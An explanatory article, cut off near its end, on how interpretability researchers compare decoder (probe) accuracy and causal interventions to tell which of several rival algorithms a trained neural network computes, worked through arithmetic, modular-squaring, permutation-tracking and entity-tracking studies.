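# Comparing decoding accuracy to tell which algorithm a neural network uses

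## Rival procedures, their intermediate variables and decoders

A neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections (the weights), but nobody writes down the steps the trained network follows to reach its answers. To recover those steps, researchers often train a decoder (also called a probe or diagnostic classifier), a small model that predicts a chosen value from the numbers inside the network.

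Researchers can use decoders to choose between two procedures that would solve the same task but compute different intermediate values. A researcher trains one decoder for each procedure to predict its values from the network's activations, then concludes that the network uses the procedure whose values the decoders predict more accurately. Researchers disagree about how strongly this evidence supports the conclusion.

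### Answers and algorithms

Identifying a network's algorithm requires knowing more than its answers. The usual framework comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for studying an information-processing system. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the networks behind chatbots. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps by which the system reaches or approximates that solution. The implementation level concerns their physical realisation, which in a network means units and weights. The paper uses bird flight as an illustration. All birds face the same aerodynamics, but species differ in how they flap and soar, and the paper treats these differences as different algorithms for the same problem.

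In machine learning, "algorithm" can mean the training procedure or the procedure that the trained network carries out. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) ask at the algorithmic level which representations and algorithms a system uses to reach its goal. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), their discussion of Deep Q-Networks, which learn to choose actions that bring reward, placed the learning algorithm at this level. The same paper argues that researchers can now study the trained model in these terms too. Comparisons of decoders concern what the trained network, with its weights fixed, computes between input and output.

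Two procedures can give the same answer to every input but differ in their intermediate variables, the values a procedure computes on the way from input to answer. In that case, we cannot tell from a network's correct answers which procedure it uses. For the purposes of decoding, two hypotheses about a network are rivals when they attribute to it procedures with the same answers but different intermediate variables.

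### The arithmetic language

A standard example is an artificial language of sums, which Sara Veldhoen introduced in a 2015 master's thesis. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016) used it in *Diagnostic Classifiers* to study how networks handle nested structure. The language has 25 words: the integers from -10 to 10, plus, minus, and the opening and closing brackets. A negative number such as -3 counts as one word. Every expression longer than a single number is fully bracketed, so each pair of brackets encloses one operator and the two expressions it combines. An expression with n numbers has 4n - 3 words. The meaning of an expression is its numerical value.

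When an expression contains subtraction, its value can depend on where the brackets are. The expression (5 - (2 - 3)) equals 6, while ((5 - 2) - 3), with the same numbers and operators in the same order, equals 0. The first is right-branching, meaning that its brackets nest on the right, and the second is left-branching. A network that ignored the brackets would give the same answer for both.

*Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing* (Hupkes, 2020) describes two procedures for evaluating these expressions one symbol at a time. Both use a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed.

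The recursive strategy evaluates each inner bracket and then combines its value with a stored outer result. It keeps a current result, which starts at 0, a current sign, which starts at plus, and a stack for each.

- At an opening bracket, put the current result and sign on their stacks, then reset the result to 0 and the sign to plus.
- At a number, add it to the current result or subtract it, according to the sign.
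- At an operator, set the sign to that operator.
- At a closing bracket, take the last stored result and sign off their stacks, and add the value of the finished bracket to that stored result or subtract it.

The cumulative strategy adds each number to a running total, or subtracts it, as soon as the number arrives, without waiting for a bracket to close. To do this, it tracks the mode, which is whether to add or subtract the next number. The total starts at 0 and the mode starts at plus. The strategy uses one stack, which stores modes.

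- At an opening bracket, put the current mode on the stack and change nothing else.
- At a number, add it to the running total or subtract it, according to the mode.
- At a minus, flip the mode. At a plus, do nothing.
- At a closing bracket, take the last stored mode off the stack and make it the current mode.

The flip applies the school rule that a minus in front of a bracket reverses the signs inside, so 5 - (2 - 3) becomes 5 - 2 + 3. A plus requires no action because the expressions are fully bracketed. Each bracket contains only one operator, and when that operator arrives, the mode is still (or once again) what it was when the bracket opened.

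Here are both strategies applied to (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), which has four numbers and so 13 symbols. Each row shows the values after processing that row's symbol.

| Step | Symbol | Recursive result | Results on the stack | Cumulative result | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | plus |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | plus |
| 3 | - | 5 | 0 | 5 | minus |
| 4 | ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | minus |
| 5 | ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | minus |
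| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | minus |
| 7 | - | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | plus |
| 8 | 3 | -1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | plus |
| 9 | ) | -1 | 0, 5 | 6 | minus |
| 10 | + | -1 | 0, 5 | 6 | minus |
| 11 | 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | -1 | minus |
| 12 | ) | -1 | 0 | -1 | minus |
| 13 | ) | -1 | empty | -1 | plus |

Both strategies end at -1, but their intermediate results first differ at the fourth symbol, where the recursive strategy stores the 5 and restarts from 0 while the cumulative strategy keeps 5 as its running result. After the 3, the recursive result is -1, the value of the bracket (2 - 3), and the cumulative result is 6, which is 5 - 2 + 3. After the 7, the cumulative result is already the final answer, but the recursive result is 6, which must still be subtracted from the stored 5.

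The two strategies also differ in what they must store. Both need to store signs, which *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) illustrates with (8 - ((5 - 7) - 2)) and (8 + ((5 - 7) - 2)). The expressions are identical after the first operator, but the cumulative strategy must add the 2 in the first, reaching 12, and subtract it in the second, reaching 4, so it needs a record of that operator. The recursive strategy needs the same record to combine the bracketed result with the 8, and it must also store the 8. In general, it must store an unfinished result for every open bracket, while the cumulative strategy stores a single total at any nesting depth.

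### Hidden states and what a decoder reads from them

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it computes a new list of numbers, called its hidden state, from the current symbol and the previous hidden state. This update is written h(t) = f(x(t), h(t-1)), where x(t) is the vector that represents the symbol at step t and h(t) is the hidden state after that symbol. In the simplest version, f multiplies both vectors by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and compresses each number into the range from -1 to 1. More elaborate versions add gates, which are learned controls on how much of the old state is kept at each step.

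The recurrent networks that Hupkes trained on the arithmetic language have a hidden state of 15 numbers. The expression in the table produces 13 of these states, and none of the numbers is labelled "running total" or "stored result". The network computes its answer from the final state alone, and training corrects only errors in that answer, so the training signal contains no intermediate value from either strategy.

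Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each position in the input and revise these vectors layer by layer, rather than carrying a single state along the sequence. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes a weighted average of information from other positions into each position's vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. A transformer's hidden state is the vector at a given position after a given layer, so a researcher training a decoder has to choose a layer as well as a step.

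A decoder needs a target, the sequence of values that one hypothesis predicts. For the expression above the recursive target is 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 2, 2, -1, -1, -1, 6, -1, -1 and the cumulative target is 0, 5, 5, 5, 5, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6, -1, -1, -1. The researcher works out both targets for a large number of expressions, runs the network on them with its weights fixed, and records the hidden states. Then the researcher fits one decoder to each target. A linear decoder predicts the value at step t as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant:

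prediction(t) = w · h(t) + b

If the hidden state has 15 numbers, the decoder has 15 weights in w and one constant b. For a variable with two values, such as the mode, the decoder computes a score with the same kind of sum and predicts plus or minus depending on which side of a threshold the score falls.

Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear decoder, which computes only a weighted sum of the hidden state, so that it would read out information already there and not do complex computation of its own. A more powerful decoder could evaluate the expression, by either strategy, from a hidden state that held only a copy of the symbols so far. Its success would then be due to the decoder's arithmetic instead of the network's. Hupkes and colleagues also argue that a linear decoder can reasonably be expected to predict whatever their networks have computed in the hidden state, because the layer that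 produces the answer is connected directly to it. A network could still, in principle, store a running total in a form that no weighted sum recovers.

Researchers score a decoder on examples that were not used to fit it, because a decoder can do well on the fitting examples just by memorising them. This score is called held-out accuracy. For a variable such as the mode, accuracy is the share of correct predictions. For a numerical variable, the two common measures are mean squared error and Pearson's r. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between prediction and target, so 0 is perfect and large errors count heavily. Pearson's r measures how closely predictions and targets follow a straight-line relation. It is 1 if they fit a rising line exactly, -1 if they fit a falling line exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation. A decoder can have a perfect r and still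 make large errors. For example, if every prediction is 3 too high, r is 1 but the mean squared error is 9.

A decoding gap is the difference in decoding accuracy between the targets of two rival hypotheses, however accuracy is measured. The gap was wide in the arithmetic experiment, where r was 0.95 for the cumulative target and 0.52 for the recursive one.

### When a gap counts as evidence

It is tempting to go straight from the better-decoded target to the procedure behind it. But a gap in favour of the cumulative target might also appear in a network that runs the recursive strategy, for instance because the two targets overlap (they agree at five of the 13 steps above) or because one of them is easier to predict from almost any hidden state. What matters is how much more often the gap would appear if the network ran one procedure than if it ran the other. A decoding gap favours procedure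 A over procedure B only to the extent that the gap is more probable if the network runs A than if it runs B:

likelihood ratio = P(gap | network runs A) / P(gap | network runs B)

This is an instance of the law of likelihood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*, evidence supports one of two incompatible hypotheses over the other exactly when the evidence is more probable on that hypothesis. The ratio of the two probabilities, whatever their absolute size, measures the strength of the support.

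Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 in 100 networks that run the cumulative strategy would show a gap at least as large as the one observed, and that 20 in 100 networks that run the recursive strategy would too. The ratio of these rates is 4, so someone who thought the two strategies equally likely beforehand, and considered no others, should now give the cumulative strategy a probability of 80%. But if the cumulative target is easy to decode from nearly any network that evaluates sums, so that 70 in 100 recursive networks would show the gap, the same observation gives a ratio of only about 1.14 and a probability of about 53%.

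The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the classical school of statistics, which goes back to R. A. Fisher and to Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law. Some of the law's defenders would also object to applying it here, because they accept only hypotheses that fix a precise probability for the data. The hypothesis that the network runs the cumulative strategy doesn't fix one, since many different networks could run that strategy, and the size of the gap would vary with how easily the running total could be decoded. Anyone who uses the ratio here has to estimate its two terms, and the estimates can be poor. That seems to be a reason to debate the estimates openly. Inferring the procedure directly from the gap still relies on an estimate, because it assumes that the gap would be rare in a network that ran the other procedure.

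A likelihood ratio also compares only the hypotheses included in it. A third procedure could track the mode just as the cumulative strategy does but keep two totals, one of the numbers to add and one of the numbers to subtract, and take the difference only at the end. For the expression in the table, the totals are 8 (from 5 and 3) and 9 (from 2 and 7), so the answer is still -1. This procedure never computes a running total of the whole expression. But if the hidden state contains both totals in linear form, a linear decoder can subtract one from the other and predict the cumulative target perfectly at every step. If 80 in 100 networks of this kind would show the gap, the ratio between the cumulative and recursive strategies is still 4. But with all three procedures equally likely beforehand, the probability of the cumulative strategy is now about 44%, the same as that of the procedure with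 two totals.

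## The case for comparing decoding accuracy

A recurrent network carries only its hidden state from one symbol to the next, so that state must contain any information about earlier symbols that the network's procedure will need later. Hupkes and colleagues base their method on this point, arguing that if a network computes or keeps track of a value, a researcher should be able to extract that value from the hidden states.

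Both failed and successful decoding can help tell which of two procedures, A or B, a network uses. If a decoder fails to recover a value that A needs, that is evidence against A. Recovering a value that only B needs is evidence for B, since a network running A would not have to compute it. Neither inference is certain, but the case for the comparison requires only that each result be less likely if the network runs A than if it runs B.

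### A running total in a small recurrent network

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 simple recurrent networks and 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs) on the arithmetic language, each with different starting weights and training expressions. Each training set contained 3,000 expressions of each of five lengths (one, two, four, five and seven numbers). Expressions with three, six, eight and nine numbers appeared only at test time, so no network could do well on them by memorising structures from training. Three of the simple networks learned nothing about the structure of the expressions, and it was unclear how much the other 17 used that structure. Most of the GRUs generalised, and their mean squared error grew slowly with length.

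The researchers first plotted the 15 numbers in the best GRU's hidden state as the network read expressions. Two of the numbers changed sharply whenever the cumulative mode flipped. But one of them barely affected the answer, and the researchers could not tell from the plots whether the network was computing the mode. A decoder can use all 15 numbers at once, and it can be scored on thousands of expressions.

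They therefore trained three linear decoders on this GRU, one each for the cumulative result, the recursive result and the mode. Hupkes and colleagues point out that decoding the network's gates would probably take a more complex decoder, because the network uses a gate's value only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step. They warn that such a decoder might infer features that the network never uses.

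The correlations of 0.95 for the cumulative result and 0.52 for the recursive result come from 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, a length not used in training. A linear relation with a correlation of 0.95 accounts for about 90% of the variance in the target, while one with a correlation of 0.52 accounts for about 27%. The mode decoder was right 98% to 100% of the time on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% of the time on expressions with nine.

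The mode result seems to me stronger evidence than the correlations.

A network that runs the recursive strategy also stores signs, but one for each open bracket. The mode is the product of these signs and the current one, so it is minus if an odd number of them are minus and plus otherwise. In (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), after the second minus, the recursive strategy's current sign is minus while the cumulative mode is plus. If a network held each of these signs separately, no weighted sum of them could reliably give the product, because whether a count is odd or even is a standard example of something a linear decoder cannot compute. High accuracy on the mode is therefore hard to explain if the network runs the recursive strategy in that form. Most of this evidence comes from longer expressions, because the mode and the recursive sign are the same when there is only one operator.

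According to Hupkes and colleagues, the cumulative hypothesis also explains why the GRU did well on new expressions, generalised to longer ones, and declined only mildly in accuracy with length. They still conclude cautiously that the network is unlikely to run a fully recursive strategy with a stack of results, and that it uses "a strategy that roughly approximates the symbolic 'cumulative strategy'". They say "roughly" because the decoders did much worse on right-branching than on left-branching expressions, and because the decoders' predictions changed smoothly where the target jumps. In the paper's closing section, they go a little further and call the network's strategy and the cumulative strategy very similar. Veldhoen and colleagues had said the same in 2016, when they still called the cumulative strategy "incremental".

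The decoding results come from one GRU, the best of the 20. The others may have performed about as well, but they may not have used the same strategy.

### Checking the decoders against interventions

The arithmetic experiment had no independent test of whether the decoders indicated the right procedure. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) ran decoders and several kinds of intervention on the same network. They trained a one-layer transformer to compute a² - b² modulo 113 (the remainder after division by 113). The network received a, b and a final marker, and gave its answer at the marker. Both a and b ranged from 0 to 112. The network trained on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs and scored 100% on the rest.

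The rival hypotheses rest on the identity a² - b² = (a + b)(a - b). The network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply their sum by their difference. Lepori and colleagues tested for all four intermediate variables (a², b², a + b and a - b) at the marker, after the attention block had brought in information about a and b.

| Test | a² | -b² | a + b | a - b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
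| Accuracy of a linear decoder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy of a nonlinear decoder | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy of circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 98% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Network's accuracy after ablating the circuit | 0.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Network's accuracy after erasing the variable | 1.8% | 1.8% | 35.3% | 35.2% |

The near-zero scores for the sum and difference are more informative than the perfect scores for the squares. Any state that identifies a also determines a². In another experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained a network on a² + b, which doesn't require computing b², yet linear and nonlinear decoders still read b² with 100% accuracy. A network that multiplied a + b by a - b might likewise have a state from which a decoder could read both squares. But a decoder should also be able to read the sum and difference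 from such a network, and in this one even the nonlinear decoder could read neither.

Circuit probing, the method the paper introduces, helps distinguish a representation of a square from a representation of the number being squared. It searches for a subset of the network's weights whose outputs form a separate cluster for each value of the variable. It then takes one example output per value and classifies each new output by its nearest example. Modulo 113, the numbers 2 and 111 both have the square 4. If the outputs only identified a, an example from 2 would not help classify 111, and accuracy would be about 50%. The 99% accuracy for a² means that the selected weights group such pairs together. For the unused b² in the other network, circuit probing reached only 54.9%.

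The interventions mostly agreed with the decoders, though some are better evidence than others. In the interchange interventions, Lepori and colleagues used a causal abstraction method to search for the part of the state that plays the role of a given variable. To test for a², they replaced that part with its value from an input with a different a, and counted a success if the network then answered as if only a² had changed. The success rate was 98% for a² and 99% for -b², but 1% for the sum and the difference. The test cannot distinguish a² from a, because swapping a would change the answer in the same way, but it is strong evidence against the rival procedure.

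The contrast from ablation (disabling the selected weights) is less impressive than it looks. The circuits for the squares contained about 53% of the parameters, and disabling half of a block could ruin a network's answers for many reasons. For the sum and the difference, circuit probing selected no weights, so there was nothing to disable and accuracy stayed at 100%. Erasing the linearly decodable information about each variable gave weaker support. Accuracy fell most for the squares, but it also fell to about 35% for the sum and difference, even though the linear decoder had not been able to find those variables.

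One method supported neither hypothesis. Lepori and colleagues altered hidden states until a decoder output a different value, then checked whether the network's answer changed to match. With linear decoders, the alteration always changed the decoder's output, but the network's answer changed as predicted in at most 1% of cases. Because every other test indicated that the network uses the squares, they conclude that the method had produced states that fool the decoder and disrupt the network's computation.

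They also ran a behavioural test of transfer learning. A network that already computes a² should learn the task a² modulo 113 faster than a network with random weights, but should have no advantage on a + b modulo 113. The learning curves showed an advantage on a² and a disadvantage on a + b. This test doesn't involve a decoder or a choice of where to intervene, so it is a useful check on both decoding and intervention.

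The experiment gives someone estimating a likelihood ratio only one case, in a very small network, where a decoding gap supported the same conclusion as the best available interventions. In the paper's second experiment, a nonlinear decoder recovered a variable that the network's task didn't require, so such agreement depends on the decoder and the variable.

### Predicting a curve across layers

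The comparison is more demanding when each hypothesis predicts how decoding accuracy will change from layer to layer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, took this approach with transformers that compose permutations, which are rearrangements of a fixed set of objects. After reading each permutation in a sequence, the network must give the current state, meaning the order of the objects after all the rearrangements so far. Three objects have 6 possible orders, and five have 120.

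Every permutation also has a parity, which is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce and even otherwise. The parity of the state is easy to find without working out the state, because it is odd exactly when the number of odd permutations so far is odd. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible states.

Li and colleagues consider four algorithms. Each one determines which states should be available at each layer, and so what a decoder should find there.

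The sequential algorithm applies one permutation per layer, so each layer makes the state available at one more position. If the sequence has T positions, a decoder that reads the state from layer l should be right at about l/T of them, so its accuracy should rise linearly with depth.

For three objects, the parallel algorithm can find every state within a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence, by tracking the parity and a count modulo 3. Decoding accuracy should jump to 100% at some layer and stay there. For five objects, researchers know of no way to do this in a fixed number of layers, and they think the required depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

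The associative algorithm relies on the fact that the grouping of permutations doesn't affect their product, as long as their order stays the same. With four permutations, a network can combine the first two and the last two, then combine the two results. In general, the vector at position t after layer l holds the product of the last 2^l permutations up to that position. The next layer combines this with the product held 2^l positions earlier, which doubles the number covered:

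product of the last 2^(l+1) permutations = (product held at position t - 2^l) × (product held at position t)

The state at a position is complete once this stretch reaches back to the start. After l layers, the first 2^l positions have complete states, so the state decoder should be right at about 2^l of the T positions, a fraction of 2^l/T. A sequence of 100 permutations needs seven layers, because 2^6 is 64 and 2^7 is 128.

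The parity-associative algorithm splits the state into its parity and the other information needed to identify the state. It computes the parity for all positions in a fixed number of early layers and builds up the rest by repeated doubling, as in the associative algorithm. Decoding accuracy should therefore reach 100% in early layers for parity, but climb exponentially with depth for the full state.

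The table gives the predictions for 100 permutations, leaving out correct guesses.

| Algorithm | State decoder after layers 2, 4 and 6 | Parity decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2%, 4%, 6% | rises with the state decoder, or stays flat |
| Parallel | 100% from a fixed layer on | 100% from a fixed layer on |
| Associative | 4%, 16%, 64% | rises with the state decoder, or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | 4%, 16%, 64% | 100% from an early layer on |

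The parity decoder's accuracy can stay flat under the sequential and associative algorithms because a network may represent the states in a way that doesn't linearly separate odd states from even ones.

A network can match a single predicted score by accident fairly easily, because anything that makes a target easier to decode will raise the score. A curve is harder to match by accident, because every point on it comes from the same target, the same kind of decoder and the same sequences. An easy target might raise accuracy at every layer, but it wouldn't make the number of readable positions double from one layer to the next, starting with the shortest sequences. The parity decoder adds a second curve that the same network has to match. Where the rival algorithms predict something different, each additional feature makes the observation less probable under them and so raises the likelihood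 ratio.

This protection has limits. If a network gathered information from a window that widens with depth but combined it by some other method, the state decoder would still improve from layer to layer. Li and colleagues call their signatures "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms, and expect the exact mechanisms to be more complex.

### The algorithms in the trained transformers

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of three objects and another million for five, and trained on 90% of them. Most of their experiments started from Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. They found two kinds of network. In both, the state decoder's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. In one kind, a linear decoder could read parity from early layers onwards, as the parity-associative algorithm predicts. In the other, parity became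 readable only at the last layer or not at all, which fits the associative algorithm. They found no evidence of the sequential or parallel algorithms.

The difficulty of the targets cannot explain the contrast, because the same two targets gave different curves in different networks. Parity is easier to guess than the state because it has only two values, but that advantage would be the same in both kinds of network. The three-object networks also matched a more precise prediction. When a network represents only the parity of the state, three of the six states remain possible, so a decoder should give the correct one a probability of a third. Li and colleagues found this value at around the second layer of the parity-associative networks.

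They tested the same predictions by patching, which means overwriting part of a network's hidden state with values from another input. They took two sequences that differed only in the first permutation, ran the network on one, and replaced its hidden states with those from the other at every position up to a chosen point. Under the associative algorithm, the effect of the first permutation moves into later positions as the layers combine longer stretches. Recovering the other sequence's answer should therefore require patching exponentially more positions at deeper layers, and it did.

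The parity-associative networks also had a region in the middle layers where restoring a stretch recovered some information about the correct state but gave it the wrong parity. Li and colleagues separated pairs of sequences whose final states had the same parity from pairs with opposite parities. The associative networks showed the same exponential pattern for both groups, while the parity-associative networks showed it only for the same-parity pairs. For opposite-parity pairs, their pattern was closer to that of the parallel algorithm, with parity computed at around layers 3 to 5. Every network whose decoding curves matched one algorithm also had that algorithm's patching pattern.

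Li and colleagues also checked the networks' attention heads, the units that determine which positions a network draws on. If a network finds parity by counting odd permutations, some of its heads should attend more to odd permutations than to even ones. For each head, the researchers measured the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations. The highest share was 90.1% in a parity-associative network for three objects and 83.6% in one for five, compared with 3.3% and 5.9% in the associative networks.

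The two kinds of network also made different errors, a difference visible without looking inside them. During training, the parity-associative networks first learned to give states of the right parity over all 100 positions, and only later learned the exact states. The associative networks improved on both together. Li and colleagues also measured the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%. This length was the same for parity and state accuracy in the associative networks, but was longer for parity accuracy in the parity-associative networks. The associative networks generally performed better on long sequences.

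The algorithm a model learned varied between training runs, sometimes when only the order of the training data differed. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first been trained on language, and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. Li and colleagues could also get models to learn the parity-associative algorithm by training them on parity first. This worked even for pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended to learn the associative one. For these larger comparisons, they classified the networks by how accuracy fell with sequence length, and did not repeat the full decoding and patching analysis on each.

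Later work found a similar split between easy and hard parts of the state where parity could not explain it. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) trained transformers on several families of permutations, including the 12 even permutations of four objects, which all have the same parity. These 12 fall into three classes of four, and a network can work out the class of the final state without knowing the order of the inputs. Over positions 17 to 100, one four-layer transformer gave a state from the correct class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time, almost exactly what it would get by identifying the class and guessing among its four members. Linear decoders could read the class from its hidden states but were near chance at identifying the member. In this case, the gap in decoding accuracy matches the gap in the accuracy of the network's answers.

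A transformer may not use the same algorithm at every sequence length. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) reports that transformers composing permutations of five objects seem to learn largely separate solutions for each length. Those networks give one answer for the whole sequence, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs to answer after every permutation, which may encourage a shared solution. When Li and colleagues separated their decoding results by length, they found that longer sequences became decodable at deeper layers, as a shared doubling procedure predicts. This is stronger evidence for a shared algorithm than a score averaged over all lengths would be, but it may not apply to networks trained to answer only once per sequence.

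### Rival hypotheses about a pretrained language model

Researchers can apply the same reasoning to a language model that they have not trained on the task. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on text and code, short descriptions of objects in seven boxes. Further sentences described objects being added, removed or moved, and the text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". A model could keep an updated record of every box as it reads, or it could wait until the unfinished sentence names a box and then gather only the information it needs for that box.

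Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear decoders on the hidden state at the final word. For each of 100 objects, a global decoder predicted which box, if any, held the object, and a local decoder predicted whether the object was in the box named at the end. For objects mentioned in the text, the global decoders' accuracy stayed below 0.3, while the local decoders' accuracy reached nearly 0.9. These scores are not directly comparable, because a global decoder chooses among eight answers (chance was about 0.12) and a local decoder chooses between two (chance was about 0.5). A third set of decoders could tell with high accuracy whether the text had mentioned an object at all. The final state therefore contained information about objects in other boxes, but a linear decoder could not reliably recover which box each was in.

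A record of all the boxes' contents could still be spread across earlier words. Tang and colleagues checked the phrases that described each change, but could not decode the affected boxes' updated contents there either.

They then compared decoding accuracy across layers to test two accounts of how the model arrives at the final contents. If it applied the changes one after another across the layers, the earlier contents of the box should be easiest to decode in earlier layers, before the final contents appear. If it combined all the changes in parallel, the earlier contents should be decodable at around the same layers as the final contents, only less accurately, because the two lists share many objects. The results followed the second pattern. Tang and colleagues contrast this with the permutation networks, which build up the state through successive layers. They suspect the difference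 arises because each sentence in the text names the objects it affects, so the model can look up the names at the end without working through the intermediate contents.

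## The case for interventions, and its limits

A decoder can show that a hidden state contains a value, but not that the network uses it. Researchers who give this objection the most weight prefer to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes as it would if the network followed a given procedure. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call decoders "fundamentally unable to directly measure causal properties of neural representations". They support this with a small network designed so that a decoder finds information with no effect on the output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a later account of the theory behind this view, warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

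Suppose, for example, that 14 of the 15 numbers in the arithmetic network's hidden state carry out the recursive strategy, while the fifteenth keeps a running total that affects neither the answer nor the other 14 numbers. A linear decoder for the cumulative target could put all its weight on the fifteenth number and reach an r of 1. But the network would still use the recursive strategy, and its answers would stay the same if a researcher replaced the fifteenth number with noise.

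How much this possibility weakens the evidence from a decoding gap depends on how often training produces such spare variables. Training does not push a network to maintain a running total that never affects its answers, but an unused value can still be decodable if it follows directly from one the network needs. For example, Lepori and colleagues could decode the unused b² because the network represented b. The objection is therefore most serious when one procedure's variables are simple functions of something the rival procedure also has to store.

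### Removing what a decoder can read

One way to test whether a network uses a value is to remove it. A linear decoder's weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the decoder's prediction depends only on where the state lies along that direction. The researcher subtracts that part of the state:

h' = h - (w · h / |w|²) w

Now w · h' is 0 for every input, so the decoder always predicts its constant b. A new decoder trained on the altered states may still recover the value from another direction, so the researcher repeats the step until linear decoders do no better than guessing, then lets the network continue from the altered states. Elazar and colleagues called this approach amnesic probing. If the network's answers stay the same, it did not need the value in a linearly readable form.

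A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the subtraction also removes anything else that lies along the same direction. Lepori and colleagues saw a drop even for variables that their linear decoder could not find. Even a clean result gives little evidence about which procedure uses the value. Removing the running total would ruin the answers of a network that uses the cumulative strategy, but also those of a network that keeps separate totals of the numbers to add and the numbers to subtract, because its answer is the difference between the two.

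Replacing the value with another one is a sharper test, because each procedure then predicts a particular wrong answer.

### Swapping a value between two sums

In an interchange intervention, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, a base and a source. While the network processes the base, the researcher replaces part of its hidden state with the same part from the source run, then lets the network finish. The researcher makes the matching swap in the hypothesised procedure and compares the two answers.

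Geiger and colleagues introduce the method with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. If so, with the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's value at that location with the source's should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. They call the hypothesized procedure a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output after every possible swap, for every variable.

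Their example involves only one hypothesis, and an obvious rival predicts the same result. If the location held y + z instead, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6, which is also 12. With the source (4, 5, 7), the original hypothesis would predict 12 and the rival would predict 13. To compare rivals, the researcher has to choose inputs for which their predictions differ.

For the bracketed sums, the base could be (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)) and the source (8 + ((9 - 2) + 3)), with the swap made just after the eighth symbol, the last number in the inner bracket. At that point, the recursive result is -1 for the base and 7 for the source, and the running total is 6 for the base and 15 for the source.

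| What the swap replaces | Answer to the base expression |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | -1 |
| The cumulative strategy's running total (6 becomes 15) | 8 |
| The recursive strategy's current result (-1 becomes 7) | -9 |
| The whole hidden state | 22 |

Under the cumulative strategy, the network still has the base's modes, so it subtracts 7 from 15 and gets 8. Under the recursive strategy, it adds 7 to the new bracket result to get 14, then subtracts 14 from the stored 5 to get -9.

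Swapping the whole hidden state can't show which strategy the network uses, because the network would continue as if it had been reading (8 + ((9 - 2) + 7)), and both strategies give 22 for that expression. It also matters that the source has a different first operator. If that operator were a minus, replacing the running total would give the same answer as replacing the whole state. A swap that accidentally carried over the whole state would then seem to support the cumulative strategy, even if the network used the recursive one.

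Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) summarises many such tests:

IIA = swaps after which the network and the procedure give the same answer / all swaps

The researcher must first find the part of the state to swap. Geiger and colleagues tried candidate locations one at a time in two networks that judge how one sentence relates logically to another. They tested whether the networks compare the sentences phrase by phrase. They found part of this phrase-by-phrase structure in a network based on the language model BERT, which scored 88% on the task, and none in a simpler recurrent network, which scored 46%.

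A running total may be spread over all 15 numbers in a hidden state, so later work learns where to make the swap. Distributed alignment search (DAS) rotates the hidden state with a matrix R, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates the result back:

h_new = R⁻¹[(1 - D) R h_base + D R h_source]

D is a matrix that selects the coordinates to swap. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts R so that the network's answers after swaps match the procedure's predictions. The researcher then measures IIA on new pairs of inputs. Like a decoder, R is fitted to make one hypothesis succeed, and researchers again compare rival hypotheses by the difference between two scores. But a rotation scores well only if the swap changes what the network does next.

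### Four procedures for a price question

The most direct counterpart to a decoding comparison is *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), in which Wu, Geiger and colleagues tested four procedures in Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They told the model to say yes if an item's price lay between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. All amounts were between $0.00 and $9.99. The model was right 85% of the time.

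Each of the four procedures would answer every question correctly. "Left Boundary" has one intermediate variable, whether the price is above the lower bound. "Left and Right Boundary" has a variable for each bound. "Mid-point Distance" computes the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is within half the range's width of that midpoint. "Bracket Identity" keeps the two bounds together as one variable and compares the price with them at the end.

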